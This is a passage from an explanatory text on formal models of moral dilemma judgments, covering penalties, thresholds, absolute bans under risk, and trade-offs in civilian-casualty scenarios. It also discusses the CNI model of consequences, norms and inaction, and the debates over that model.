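The table uses the invented weights from the earlier example of strong resistance, where $u$ is 0.7 and the penalty is 3.65, or about 5.2 lives. The threshold is a net gain of 1,000 lives. In the two penalty columns, the softmax rule turns $D$ into a probability. Each of the last two columns assumes everybody follows that column's rule without error.

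| Dilemma | Penalty per act | Penalty per person killed | Threshold | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 5% act | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Kill 1 to save 5 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Kill 1 to save a million | Over 99% | Over 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Kill 100 to save 200 | Over 99% | Under 1% | 0% | 0% |

The two penalties give identical predictions whenever one person dies, which covers nearly every trolley case. Their predictions differ in the last row because a single penalty worth 5.2 lives is small compared with a net gain of 100 lives, but 100 such penalties are worth about 520 lives, which is more than the gain.

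Choice modellers, who estimate formulas like these from surveys, have proposed another kind of penalty. In 2018 Caspar Chorus and colleagues modelled aversion to *taboo trade-offs*, which are exchanges between things that people think belong to separate spheres, such as money and human life. They subtracted an extra amount from any option that involved such an exchange, and found a sizeable penalty in people's answers. This resembles the fixed penalty per act, because making the exchange at all triggers it. But the trolley cases exchange lives for lives, so a modeller who applied this penalty to them would have to explain why killing and saving belong to separate spheres.

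### How a penalty imitates a threshold

If people always chose the option with the higher value, a penalty of 5.2 lives would be a low threshold. They would refuse to kill one person to save six, a net gain of five, but would kill one to save seven.

The softmax rule makes this cutoff gradual. It predicts that 46% of people will act to save six, 63% to save seven and 93% to save ten. If people answered much more consistently, the weights would be larger. With every weight ten times larger, the model would predict 18% for six and over 99% for seven.

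A smooth curve in the pooled data doesn't show that anyone is weighing a penalty, because sharp thresholds that differ from person to person could produce an equally smooth curve. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to ask the same person about many different numbers of lives saved and see whether her answers change once or go back and forth.

The penalty and threshold formulas also differ above the threshold. Suppose an agent can save 2,000 people by killing one, or save 1,998 of them without killing anybody. The first option has a net gain of 1,999 lives, but a penalty of 5.2 lives makes it worse than the second. On the threshold formula, 1,999 exceeds the threshold of 1,000, so the constraint no longer applies and the agent should kill someone to save one extra life. A threshold deontologist could avoid this by measuring the gain against the best option that kills nobody, but that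 is a different formula, and a dataset with two options per dilemma can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Counting acts or counting victims

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied both the number of people killed and the number saved. In their first study, 110 people read about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only if bystanders die. Each participant saw one version and rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that Harry should go ahead. The average rating was −2.2 for killing 99 to save 100, 0.1 for killing one to save two, and 2.2 for killing one to save 100.

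A fixed penalty per act can't explain the gap between the first two averages, because both plans save one extra life. It also fails in the follow-up studies, where the plans killed one to save two, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. A fixed penalty predicts that support will climb steeply as the net gain rises from one life to 100, but support was 49%, 48% and 59% in an abstract story, and 80%, 80% and 77% in a more detailed one about intercepting a missile. People seemed to respond to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

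The penalty per person killed does depend on a ratio. $D$ is positive whenever

$$\frac{n}{k} > 1 + \frac{\lambda}{u}$$

so if the penalty is worth one life, the agent should act when she would save more than twice as many people as she kills. However, this formula makes a poor prediction when the modeller combines it with softmax and gives everybody the same weights. In the missile story, 80% support for killing one to save two corresponds to a $D$ of about 1.4. Multiplying both numbers by ten multiplies $D$ by ten, and the model then predicts that practically everybody will support killing 10 to save 20. Support stayed at 80%.

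One remedy is to use the logarithm of the ratio, $D = \beta \ln(n/k) - \lambda$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the logarithm. Another is to keep the penalty for each person killed, but let its size vary between participants and assume that each participant's answers contain little noise. The same four fifths of participants would then accept every rescue that saves twice as many people as it kills. These studies can't distinguish between these models because each participant rated only one plan. Only about 45 people rated each plan, and Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller effect of the net gain.

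### Where the threshold could come from

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a threshold in an article about torture. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore held that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough people are at risk. A deontologist who accepts this view doesn't have to say that a city should perish to spare one man. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and absolutists still accept its implications.

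Alexander objected that setting the threshold at 1,000 lives, rather than 900 or 2,000, is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, which he wrote with Moore, treats this as the main difficulty for the threshold view. He also found a strange implication. If the number of people at risk is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible for an agent to endanger one more person so that she may then kill an innocent man to save everyone else, including the person she just endangered.

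That problem comes from the jump in the formula. If the threshold is 1,000 people at risk and 999 are in danger, an agent who does nothing lets all 999 die. An agent who first endangers one more person can then kill the man and save the rest without a violation, unless another rule forbids endangering people. A penalty gives an agent who compares whole plans no reason to do this. Its size is the same however many people are in danger, so if killing the man was worse than doing nothing, endangering someone and then killing him is worse too.

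A penalty also weakens the charge of arbitrariness. The killing is slightly worse than doing nothing just below the break-even point and slightly better just above it, so saving one more person never changes the killing from a terrible wrong into a duty. But the philosopher still has to justify the size of the penalty.

Some threshold deontologists let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a baby takes much more to justify than stepping on a snail. The penalty per person killed works this way, since killing ten people requires ten times the benefit that killing one does. The same encyclopedia entry warns that such a sliding scale may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent herself does.

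Cook argues in a thesis that thresholds need not be arbitrary, because we can locate them by a democratic appeal to common moral intuitions. A survey would then be evidence about the right threshold as well as public opinion. But about half of participants favoured killing one person to save two in the abstract story, compared with four fifths in the missile story, so Cook's method needs a way to decide which wording counts.

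Either figure is far below the threshold philosophers have had in mind. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues point out that threshold deontology doesn't require a catastrophe before killing is permitted, and they suggest that many people hold the view with a low threshold. Support in their study rose from 27% for killing 99 to save 100 to 80% for killing one to save 100. This fits their suggestion, because a population of only strict utilitarians and strict absolutists would support every plan with a net gain equally. But each participant saw only one plan, so the researchers never observed an individual crossing a threshold.

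### Absolute bans and small risks of killing

An absolutist doesn't have to say how many lives would justify killing someone, but she may have to defend a cutoff for how likely an act must be to kill an innocent person before the ban covers it. Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so if the ban covered every act that might kill an innocent person, she could hardly do anything.

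If the ban is coded as a value of minus infinity, any option with some chance of killing has an expected value of minus infinity, however small that chance is. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing then gets the same score as a certainty of killing.

The obvious way to repair an absolute ban is to forbid only acts whose probability of killing an innocent person is above some limit. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a difficulty for this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using a case about two skiers that is also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Each skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him dead. You may kill a skier who is doing it deliberately, but you must never kill one who has no idea what he is doing. You can't tell whether either skier is acting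 deliberately.

If the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is $1 - 0.94^2$, or about 11.6%, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would let you kill both with two bullets but not with one, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets makes the difference.

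Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each possible victim. On their view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 6% risk of wrongful death. Michael Huemer objected that a limit of 0.1% per person would allow an agent to expose 10,000 people to a risk of 0.09% each, which would kill nine of them on average, but not to expose a single person to a risk of 0.11%. Jackson and Smith also noted that the original problem returns when several acts each put the same person at risk.

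Another approach gives each option two scores, the first for violations of the ban and the second for lives, and compares the second only if the options tie on the first. This works well when the agent knows which options involve killing. When she is unsure, she would have to accept any number of deaths to reduce her chance of killing even slightly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that finite numbers can also express a ban. Suppose the value of saving lives levels off and never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No rescue can then justify an act that is certain to kill. A risk $p$ of killing has an expected value of $-1{,}000p$, so the agent may run a risk of nearly 10% for a large enough rescue, but only a much smaller risk for a modest one.

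This solution has a drawback in choices that involve no killing. Suppose the value of saving $n$ people is $100n/(n+50)$. Saving 1,000 people is then worth 95.2, and saving a million is worth just under 100, so the agent would prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a 95% chance of saving a million. A modeller who uses a bounded function to represent a ban should check that respondents care so little about the extra lives.

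People's answers suggest that they weigh a risk of killing roughly by the expected number of deaths. Ryazanov and colleagues' participants were about as favourable to a 2% chance of killing one person to save two as to certainly killing one to save 100 (ratings of 2.0 and 2.2). Nelkin and colleagues report the same for a 1% chance of killing 100 people and the certain death of one, when either would save five. A penalty per person killed, multiplied by the probability, predicts this, whereas a fixed penalty per act, multiplied in the same way, would make the 1% chance much easier to accept.

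Other results don't fit any formula based on expected deaths. Participants were confident that, to save two people, Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of dying from 0% to 25%, but thought he should not raise it from 75% to 100%. Both changes add one expected death. When people chose between two rockets, they preferred one with a 25% chance of killing four bystanders to one that would certainly kill one bystander, although they had rated the two almost equally when they saw them separately. A modeller who wants to include risk will probably need an extra penalty for making somebody's death certain, and should not mix ratings of single plans with choices between plans.

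### Whose killings count

All four formulas apply to what the agent does. A function that scores only the resulting state of the world can't represent a constraint, however much more it penalises each killing than each death from other causes.

Suppose you can kill one person to stop two murderers from killing one victim each. If every death costs $u$ and every killing a further $\lambda$, the two options have these values:

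$$v(\text{refuse}) = -2(u + \lambda) \qquad v(\text{kill}) = -(u + \lambda)$$

Killing is better by $u + \lambda$, so a larger penalty strengthens the case for killing. A consequentialist may accept this conclusion, as Rawling explains in *Deontology*, but a deontologist would reject it.

Critics find her refusal paradoxical, and Robert Nozick and Samuel Scheffler made this *paradox of deontology* central to the modern debate. To reproduce the refusal, the function has to subtract $\lambda$ only for an agent's own killings, which gives the same outcome different values for different agents. Refusing then has a value of $-2u$ and killing a value of $-(u+\lambda)$, so she refuses as long as $\lambda$ is greater than $u$.

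Indexing the function to a person is not quite enough, because the penalty must also apply only to what that person would be doing now. If it applied to every killing in his lifetime, Thomson's surgeon who poisoned his own patients should operate, killing one person so that he does not end up having killed several. An intervention penalty already meets this requirement, because the modeller attaches it to an option and not to a tally of killings.

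Nelkin and colleagues have some evidence that ordinary people index their judgements in this way. In their scenario, terrorists were going to kill the people Harry could save, so his plan always reduced the number of killings. Anyone who simply thought killings were especially bad events should have supported the plan even when it meant killing 99 people to save 100, but only 27% did. Random error is an unlikely explanation, since it would pull support towards one half but not below it.

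A function that includes the agent's own killings can also reproduce an absolutist's verdicts, by ranking every outcome in which she has killed an innocent person below every outcome in which she has only let people die. Philosophers call this translation *consequentializing*. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele argued in 2010 for representing deontological views within decision theory. Under such a representation, an agent can follow a rule while her choices also maximise the expected value of some function.

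Philosophers disagree about whether a deontologist becomes a consequentialist if her theory is rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. James Dreier argued in 1993 that the deeper division is between theories that give every agent the same aims and theories that don't. Douglas Portmore thinks deontologists should welcome the translation, because it preserves their verdicts and the attractive idea that an agent may always bring about the outcome she has most reason to prefer. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that consequentialism would be empty if every moral theory counted as a version of it. On his definition, a consequentialist must rank outcomes the same way for all agents, so a function with a penalty for one's own killings would not be consequentialist.

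Brown's definition is closer to the utilitarian account, in which it doesn't matter who does the killing. The translation also loses the deontologist's explanation. She thinks that pushing the man wrongs him, whereas the function ranks a world in which she has pushed him as worse from her point of view. Both lead to the same choice, so a value function can fit someone's refusals well even if she wasn't ranking outcomes.

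### Compromises about killing civilians

A respondent in the footbridge case can only push or refuse. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 American adults dilemmas with intermediate options. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A bombs B's civilians, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if A spares all the civilians, and none will die if it kills four million civilians. Respondents could also choose a compromise, such as one in which two million civilians and three million soldiers die.

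Each respondent answered 21 scenarios, in which every civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, and then answered them again with a different description of who had wanted the war. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had, 14% of respondents spared every civilian every time, 17% always minimised total deaths, and 6% switched between these extremes. The other 64% chose an intermediate option at least once. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

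None of the four formulas leads to a compromise, except by mistake. With a fixed penalty per act, someone who bombs at all has already paid and should go on to save the most lives. The threshold and the ban also permit only the extremes. The penalty per person killed is less obvious. Write it as a weighted sum of the civilians spared, $c$, and the soldiers saved, $s$:

$$v = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)s$$

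If $\alpha$ is 0.75, one civilian counts for as much as three soldiers. Killing a civilian is then a bad exchange if it saves 2.9 soldiers and a good one if it saves 3.1, however many civilians have already been killed. The best choice therefore jumps from sparing every civilian to sparing none when the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed passes three.

The compromises could still have been careless answers, so Guzmán and colleagues tested whether they were consistent, using the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* from economics. Under this axiom, if a person's choices show that she prefers one outcome to another, her other choices must not show the reverse, even indirectly.

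An invented respondent makes inconsistent choices in two of the actual scenarios. In the first, she spares no civilians and saves six million soldiers, although she could have spared one million civilians and saved four million soldiers. In the second, she spares one million civilians and saves three million soldiers, although she could have spared no civilians and saved seven million soldiers. Her first choice implies that zero civilians and six million soldiers is better than one million and four million, which is plainly better than one million and three million. Her second choice implies that one million and three million is at least as good as zero and seven million, which is plainly better than zero and six million. Her choices therefore rank zero and six million both above and below one million and three million.

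A respondent could make up to 152 such violations over the 21 scenarios, and simulated respondents who answered at random made a median of 61. When neither side had wanted the war, 71% of the real respondents made none. Among those who compromised, 59% made none and 92% made seven or fewer. Only 39% of simulated respondents who were perfectly consistent apart from one random slip made none.

So most of the compromises were not mistakes, and most respondents did not treat sparing civilians as an absolute demand. This counts against Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene's proposal that people experience the prohibition on harm as non-negotiable. But consistency doesn't show that people weighed the lives carefully. It seems that an inflexible rule could also produce consistent compromises, although Guzmán and colleagues say that none could. Apart from the effects of rounding, somebody who always killed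 half of the available civilians would pass the test for consistency, because killing half always maximises the product $c \times s$. Respondents as a group were more flexible than that, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them.

To describe the average answers, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a curved value function. With its curvature parameter rounded to 2, it becomes:

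$$v = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

The square roots make the first million civilians spared worth more than the next million, so it is usually best to spare some but not all. If each civilian killed saves $r$ soldiers, the best share of soldiers to save is $r(1-\alpha)/(r(1-\alpha)+\alpha)$. When neither side had wanted the war, the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.61, so the best share is 56% if each civilian killed saves two soldiers and 82% if each saves seven. The fitted $\alpha$ rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49, or roughly equal weight for soldiers and civilians, when the civilians had supported the war. Modellers can therefore expect the strength of the resistance to depend on what the victims have chosen. These weights are averages over people who compromised and people who never did, so they may not describe many individuals.

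### Pain for one person or for several

Someone may protect a single victim without accepting any rule against harming people. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members, and a person with similar views might want to keep anyone from suffering too much.

Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, tried to separate this concern from a rule against causing harm. Their 68 participants in South Korea first endured 20 seconds of painfully cold water. They then repeatedly decided whether one stranger or each member of a group of three or four should undergo the same test for between 30 and 180 seconds. The single person's test was always at least as long as each group member's, but no longer than the group's tests combined. Choosing the group therefore spared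 the one person but caused at least as much pain overall, and usually more.

The experimenters said that they would carry out one of the choices on real people. They never did, but participants rated their belief in the experimenters' claim at 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

On average, participants spared the one in 59% of trials. This doesn't mean that 59% of people always did so. To explain the choices, Zoh and colleagues fitted a value function that weighs the worst individual outcome against the total:

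$$D = (1-\alpha)(N C_g - C_1) - \alpha(C_1 - C_g + \varphi)$$

Here $D$ is the value of giving the pain to the one person minus the value of giving it to the group. $C_1$ is that person's time in the water, $C_g$ is the time for each of the $N$ group members, and $\varphi$ adjusts how much extra pain for one person is acceptable. A participant with $\alpha = 0$ would care only about the total. The average fitted $\alpha$ was 0.95.

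That sounds much more extreme than sparing the one in 59% of trials, but the formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

$$D = [1 + (1-\alpha)(N-1)]\,C_g - C_1 - \alpha\varphi$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.95, each group member after the first adds 5% as much as the first, so a group of four counts as 1.15 people. The fitted $\varphi$ averaged about −10 seconds, which partly offsets this discount. On these averages, if the alternative were 60 seconds of pain for each of four people, or 240 seconds in total, a participant would give the pain to the one person only if it lasted less than about 78 seconds.

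Zoh and colleagues interpret $\varphi$ as a threshold for what a person could reasonably agree to bear. In the formula it is a constant, so it works like a fixed penalty, or here a fixed allowance. It would also include the effect of any other general tendency to pick the one person. Its value varied widely between participants, and for some it had the opposite sign.

These participants gave far less weight to numbers than Ryazanov and colleagues' participants did, perhaps because sharing out pain makes people think about fairness. Zoh and colleagues suggest that some refusals in older dilemma studies may have come from concern for the worst-off person, but this is doubtful for the trolley cases. Somebody dies whether or not the agent pushes the man, so the worst-off person is equally badly off either way. Under a rule based only on the worst-off person's outcome, one death and five would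 be equally bad, so the rule can't explain why people refuse to push.

The experiment also varied what would happen if the participant did nothing. In some trials a lever already pointed at the one person, in others at the group, and in the rest there was no default. Zoh and colleagues found no general preference for the default, but it must have had some effect. Participants spared the one more often when the lever already pointed at the group than when it pointed at the one, which implies that they left it alone more than half the time across those two conditions together. They still often moved the lever away from the one, because the default's effect was too weak to override their concern for that person.

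## Separating a moral norm from a reluctance to act

In the standard trolley cases, unlike in Zoh and colleagues' experiment, sparing the one person never requires action. A refusal to push the large man could therefore come from a moral norm against killing or from *inaction bias*, a tendency to prefer not acting regardless of the outcomes and moral norms.

In the original footbridge case, someone who wants to protect the man and someone who would rather not get involved both refuse to push him. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review by the psychologists Bertram Gawronski and Nyx Ng, separates these motives with a reversed case. The man is about to fall off the bridge. If he falls, he will die and his body will stop the trolley, so the five will live. You can save him by grabbing his arm, but then the five will die. Someone who wants to protect the man should grab his arm, while someone who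 would rather not get involved should let him fall.

Inaction bias is related to *omission bias*, the tendency to judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm. Omission bias could make people prefer inaction, but so could a general reluctance to act, which would also affect choices that have nothing to do with morality.

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed part of the problem with *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. They compared trolley-like dilemmas, in which a harmful act does the most good, with dilemmas in which it does not. In their model, concern for outcomes determines the answer with probability $U$. When it does not, an objection to the harmful act determines the answer with probability $D$. People therefore reject the act with probability $U + (1-U)D$ when it does not do the most good, and with probability $(1-U)D$ when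 it does. If someone rejects 80% of the acts in the first case and 40% in the second, $U$ is the difference, 0.4, and $D$ is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

This method distinguishes people who accept a sacrifice because it saves lives from people who don't mind harming others, since the second group would accept the pointless harms too. But rejecting an act always means doing nothing, so $D$ combines moral objections with inaction bias.

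### The CNI model

Gawronski and colleagues introduced the *CNI model* in 2017. It uses additional dilemmas, in which a norm requires people to act, to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

Each scenario has four versions. One scenario draws on the 2014 debate over whether to bring Kent Brantly, an American doctor with Ebola, home from Liberia. In it, participants imagine running a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus.

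| Version | The proposed act | Norm favours | Consequences favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing for a large benefit | Give the student a medication that will kill her but stop the virus, which is deadly to seniors and children | Not acting | Acting |
| Killing for a small benefit | Give her the same medication, when the virus causes only severe stomach cramps in others | Not acting | Not acting |
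| Rescue at a small cost | Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, and risk spreading the virus that causes cramps | Acting | Acting |
| Rescue at a large cost | Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment, and risk spreading the deadly virus | Acting | Not acting |

The model treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree:

1. With probability C, the participant chooses whatever has the better consequences.
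2. If consequences don't settle the answer, then with probability N she follows the norm, by refusing to kill or by carrying out the rescue.
3. If the norm doesn't settle it either, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

An I of 0.5 means no general preference between acting and not acting. The probability of acting in each version is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to acting.

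| Version | Probability of acting | If C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Killing for a large benefit | $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.489 |
| Killing for a small benefit | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.189 |
| Rescue at a small cost | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.769 |
| Rescue at a large cost | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.469 |

In this invented example, participants reach the third step with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They then act 45% of the time, which adds 0.42 × 0.45 = 0.189 to the probability of acting in every row. That probability rises by another 0.3 in rows where consequences favour acting, and by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 in rows where the norm favours acting.

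Researchers observe the percentages and calculate C, N and I from them. C is the difference between the two killing versions (0.489 − 0.189 = 0.3). The difference between killing for a small benefit and rescue at a large cost is 0.28, and dividing this by 1 − C gives N. Researchers can then calculate I from any row.

The model has three unknowns and is fitted to four percentages, so it can fail in only one way. It requires consequences to make the same difference in the killing versions as in the rescue versions, as they do here (0.3 in both). With real data, researchers fit the three values and test whether the remaining gap between predicted and observed percentages is too large to be due to chance. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that the model has fitted adequately in all but a few studies.

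The order of the steps is arbitrary. If the norm came first and consequences second, the model would fit the same percentages equally well, but C would be 0.42 and N would be 0.28. So an N higher than C doesn't show that a group cares more about norms than about consequences. Comparing C or N between groups is safer. When researchers reversed the order and reanalysed all the data from the 2017 paper, every original result held.

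An alternative called the CAN algorithm avoids the issue by calculating the scores side by side. Its N, for example, is the average rate of acting in the rescue versions minus the average rate in the killing versions, which is 0.28 here. But its three scores are often highly correlated, so an effect on one can look like an effect on another unless the researcher controls for this.

### What 67 studies found

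Gawronski and Ng collected 67 studies that used the CNI model, with 16,532 participants in total. In one of these, American participants answered the dilemmas twice, a month apart. The correlation between their first and second scores was 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

I is harder to measure, probably because it depends on answers that most people rarely give. Under the model's equations, it can be calculated from just two kinds: killing the student to prevent stomach cramps, and declining to save her life when the only risk to others is stomach cramps. In the worked example, these make up 18.9% and 23.1% of answers to their respective versions, so I is 0.231/(0.189 + 0.231) = 0.55. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, call such answers "perverse" because neither consequences nor norms support them. The model can't estimate I for somebody who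 gives none of these answers.

In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies that developed or tested measures of life-and-death moral decisions. They judged only two of the measures sound, and thought both were too narrow to serve as a standard.

The most relevant evidence on the trolley problem itself comes from 702 Polish participants who answered the CNI dilemmas as well as the switch and footbridge cases. People with a higher C were more willing to act in both cases, and people with a higher N were less willing. C had the stronger link with choices in the switch case, and N in the footbridge case. A higher I was linked to refusing to push, but not significantly to refusing to turn the trolley. The lack of a significant link could be due to the low reliability of the I score, since random error in a score weakens its correlation with other measures.

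These results suggest that refusals to push the man reflect both a moral norm and a reluctance to act, so attributing a fitted penalty entirely to either one is probably wrong. But the links are correlations between answers to different stories, so they don't show how much of any one person's refusal comes from each source.

#### Asking what is acceptable and asking what one would do

Studies comparing whether participants find an act acceptable with whether they would do it have given inconsistent results for trolley-like dilemmas. The CNI studies suggest an explanation. When Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that compared both wordings, they found that asking what people would do was associated with lower sensitivity to moral norms (N, correlation −0.15) and a stronger general preference for inaction (I, correlation 0.22), with no detectable difference in sensitivity to consequences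 (C). In trolley-like dilemmas, lower N makes people more willing to kill and higher I makes them less willing to act, so the two effects may offset each other.

Lower sensitivity to norms (N) makes people more willing to kill for a large benefit, while a stronger preference for inaction (I) makes them less willing, so the two effects can cancel out. In the worked example, suppose that changing the question lowers N from 0.40 to 0.34 and raises I from 0.55 to 0.59. A researcher who used only trolley-like dilemmas would see no change, because the share who would kill for a large benefit stays at 49%. But the share who would carry out the rescue at a large cost falls from 47% to 43%.

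A modeller should therefore avoid pooling answers to the two questions, even if the percentages are the same. The personal question may also be a poor measure of a moral norm, because the general reluctance to act affects its answers more.

#### Reasons, doubts and culture

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) tested the theory that refusals come from emotion. The researchers told some participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers and others to trust their intuitions. In three experiments, thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to moral norms (N), regardless of how long people took to answer. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity to consequences (C) or on the general preference for inaction (I). Following a norm can therefore be a considered response, which is another reason to keep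 N separate from a reluctance to act.

In the first of these experiments, with 165 participants, the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted killing for a large benefit. An experiment using only the trolley-like version would have missed the effect, as was also true for the wording of the question.

Four experiments in *Beyond Trolleyology* compared dilemmas in which the outcomes "will" happen with dilemmas in which they "might". Uncertainty reduced sensitivity to consequences (C) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity to moral norms (N) or the general preference for inaction (I). This supports treating a respondent's disbelief that a body could stop a trolley as a lower expected benefit, not a stronger objection to killing.

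Researchers have also used the model to clarify at least one cultural difference. Japanese participants had a higher I than Americans in two comparisons, while results for C and N were inconsistent. One of these comparisons also included Chinese participants, whose preference for inaction was similar to the Americans'. A researcher who found that fewer people in Japan would turn the trolley should therefore check for inaction bias before concluding that norms against killing are stronger there.

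Some evidence suggests that N measures more than a habit of answering dilemmas. In two studies, participants predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their accuracy, which gave them a chance to lie. Those with a higher N were less likely to report suspiciously good results, whether the reward was money for themselves or a donation to charity. C did not predict lying for charity, although a person who cared only about outcomes might have thought such a lie worthwhile.

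### The dispute over what counts as a norm

Baron and Goodwin's most basic objection is that a preference for inaction is part of deontology. A rule such as "first, do no harm" makes people reluctant to act whenever acting could hurt someone. Their example is a 1990 study in which many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease. If a bias against acting fully explained this, Baron and Goodwin would say that it made those people reject the utilitarian answer, rather than treat it as something to remove before looking for deontological judgements.

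Gawronski and Ng accept that the patterns measured by N and I could both count as deontological. They still want to separate the two because an influence can affect only one of them, or push them in opposite directions, as the change of wording does. That is a good reason to estimate both, but it doesn't show that N measures the constraint on killing.

Someone who takes a strict view of Foot's duty not to injure people never kills an innocent person but otherwise does whatever saves the most lives. She will not give the student the fatal medication in either version. She will take the student out of quarantine if other people risk only stomach cramps. If they could die, she will leave the student there, because this kills nobody and taking the student out could spread a deadly disease.

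This person acts in one version out of four, and no values of C, N and I produce that pattern. Consequences affect her choices only in the rescue versions, but in the model they must change the probability of acting by the same amount in the killing and rescue versions. The closest fit is C = 0.33, N = 0.5 and I = 1. It wrongly predicts that she would kill for a large benefit a third of the time. It also assigns her the strongest possible preference for inaction, although she acted in the only version where she could do the most good without killing anyone.

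People who follow this rule strictly can't be very common in the samples where the model fits well, unless other people's answers offset theirs. But the example shows that the I parameter can include the constraint a modeller is trying to find. Someone with a high N, by contrast, will save the person immediately at risk even when doing so greatly harms others. Few deontologists think morality requires this.

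#### Norms of unequal strength

Baron and Goodwin also doubt that anyone can reverse a dilemma without changing the strength of the norm. In one CNI scenario, a surgeon can kill a patient and use his organs to save others. In the reversed version, the participant can stop another surgeon from doing this. Most people probably think the prohibition on killing the patient is stricter than the duty to intervene. If so, they will be more likely to do nothing in both versions, even if they have no general reluctance to act.

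The model can't distinguish these explanations because they can produce the same probabilities of acting. Suppose that a group has no preference for inaction (I = 0.5), but follows the norm against killing with probability 0.46 and the norm requiring rescue with probability 0.34. If C is 0.3, the four probabilities of acting are 0.489, 0.189, 0.769 and 0.469, the same as in the earlier example. The model would fit them perfectly, with estimates of N = 0.4 and I = 0.55. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the two norms are equally strong.

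Gawronski and Ng reply that the model allows for unequal norms, because any extra strictness about killing appears in I. The arithmetic confirms this. But if I includes that strictness, it isn't purely a preference for inaction "whatever the moral norms", and a modeller who subtracts I as a bias will also subtract part of the constraint against killing.

#### Disagreement about the dilemmas

Participants may not share the researchers' view of which option has the better consequences or which one a norm supports. A participant might think that stopping another surgeon could provoke retaliation or weaken the lines of authority in a hospital, or that the surgeon may know something she doesn't. If she stands aside for those reasons, she is thinking about consequences, but the model counts her answer as a failure to follow a norm. Baron and Goodwin asked participants to judge the norms and consequences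 themselves and found enough disagreement to explain many of the original results.

Gawronski and Ng respond that C and N describe patterns in people's answers and make no claim about their thoughts. A participant has a high N if she tends to prevent the immediate harm described in the story, whether or not she has any norm in mind. They also cite a check of each scenario, in which answers changed as expected in all but one. They recommend dropping that scenario, which involves paying guerrillas a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, and keeping the other 11.

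This reply supports using the model to describe answers, but it also means that a high N alone isn't enough to infer that people are following a moral rule. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) raise the related objection that the model's tree allows no mistakes once consequences or norms have determined an answer. If a participant means to save the most lives but misjudges which option would do so, the model treats her answer as uninfluenced by consequences. They conclude that CNI results can't test whether people have separate utilitarian and deontological ways of thinking, because researchers have to assign each answer to one of them in advance.

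### Letting people decline to answer

In a 2024 paper, Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer found a way to test whether C and N stay the same across the four versions. They let participants skip a dilemma if they couldn't decide. With this third possible response, each version gives two independent percentages instead of one, so they can estimate more quantities.

*Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) uses a CNIS model, in which the S stands for skipping. In this model, participants skip only if neither consequences nor norms have settled the answer. They then choose at random among action, inaction and skipping, with unequal probabilities. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had eight parameters: a separate C (consequences) for each of the four dilemma types, one N (norms) for prohibitions and another for requirements to act, a single I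 (inaction) and a single S.

C unsurprisingly varies. Preventing a deadly epidemic is a much better reason to act than preventing stomach cramps, so it should determine people's answers more often. The original model uses the same C for both cases.

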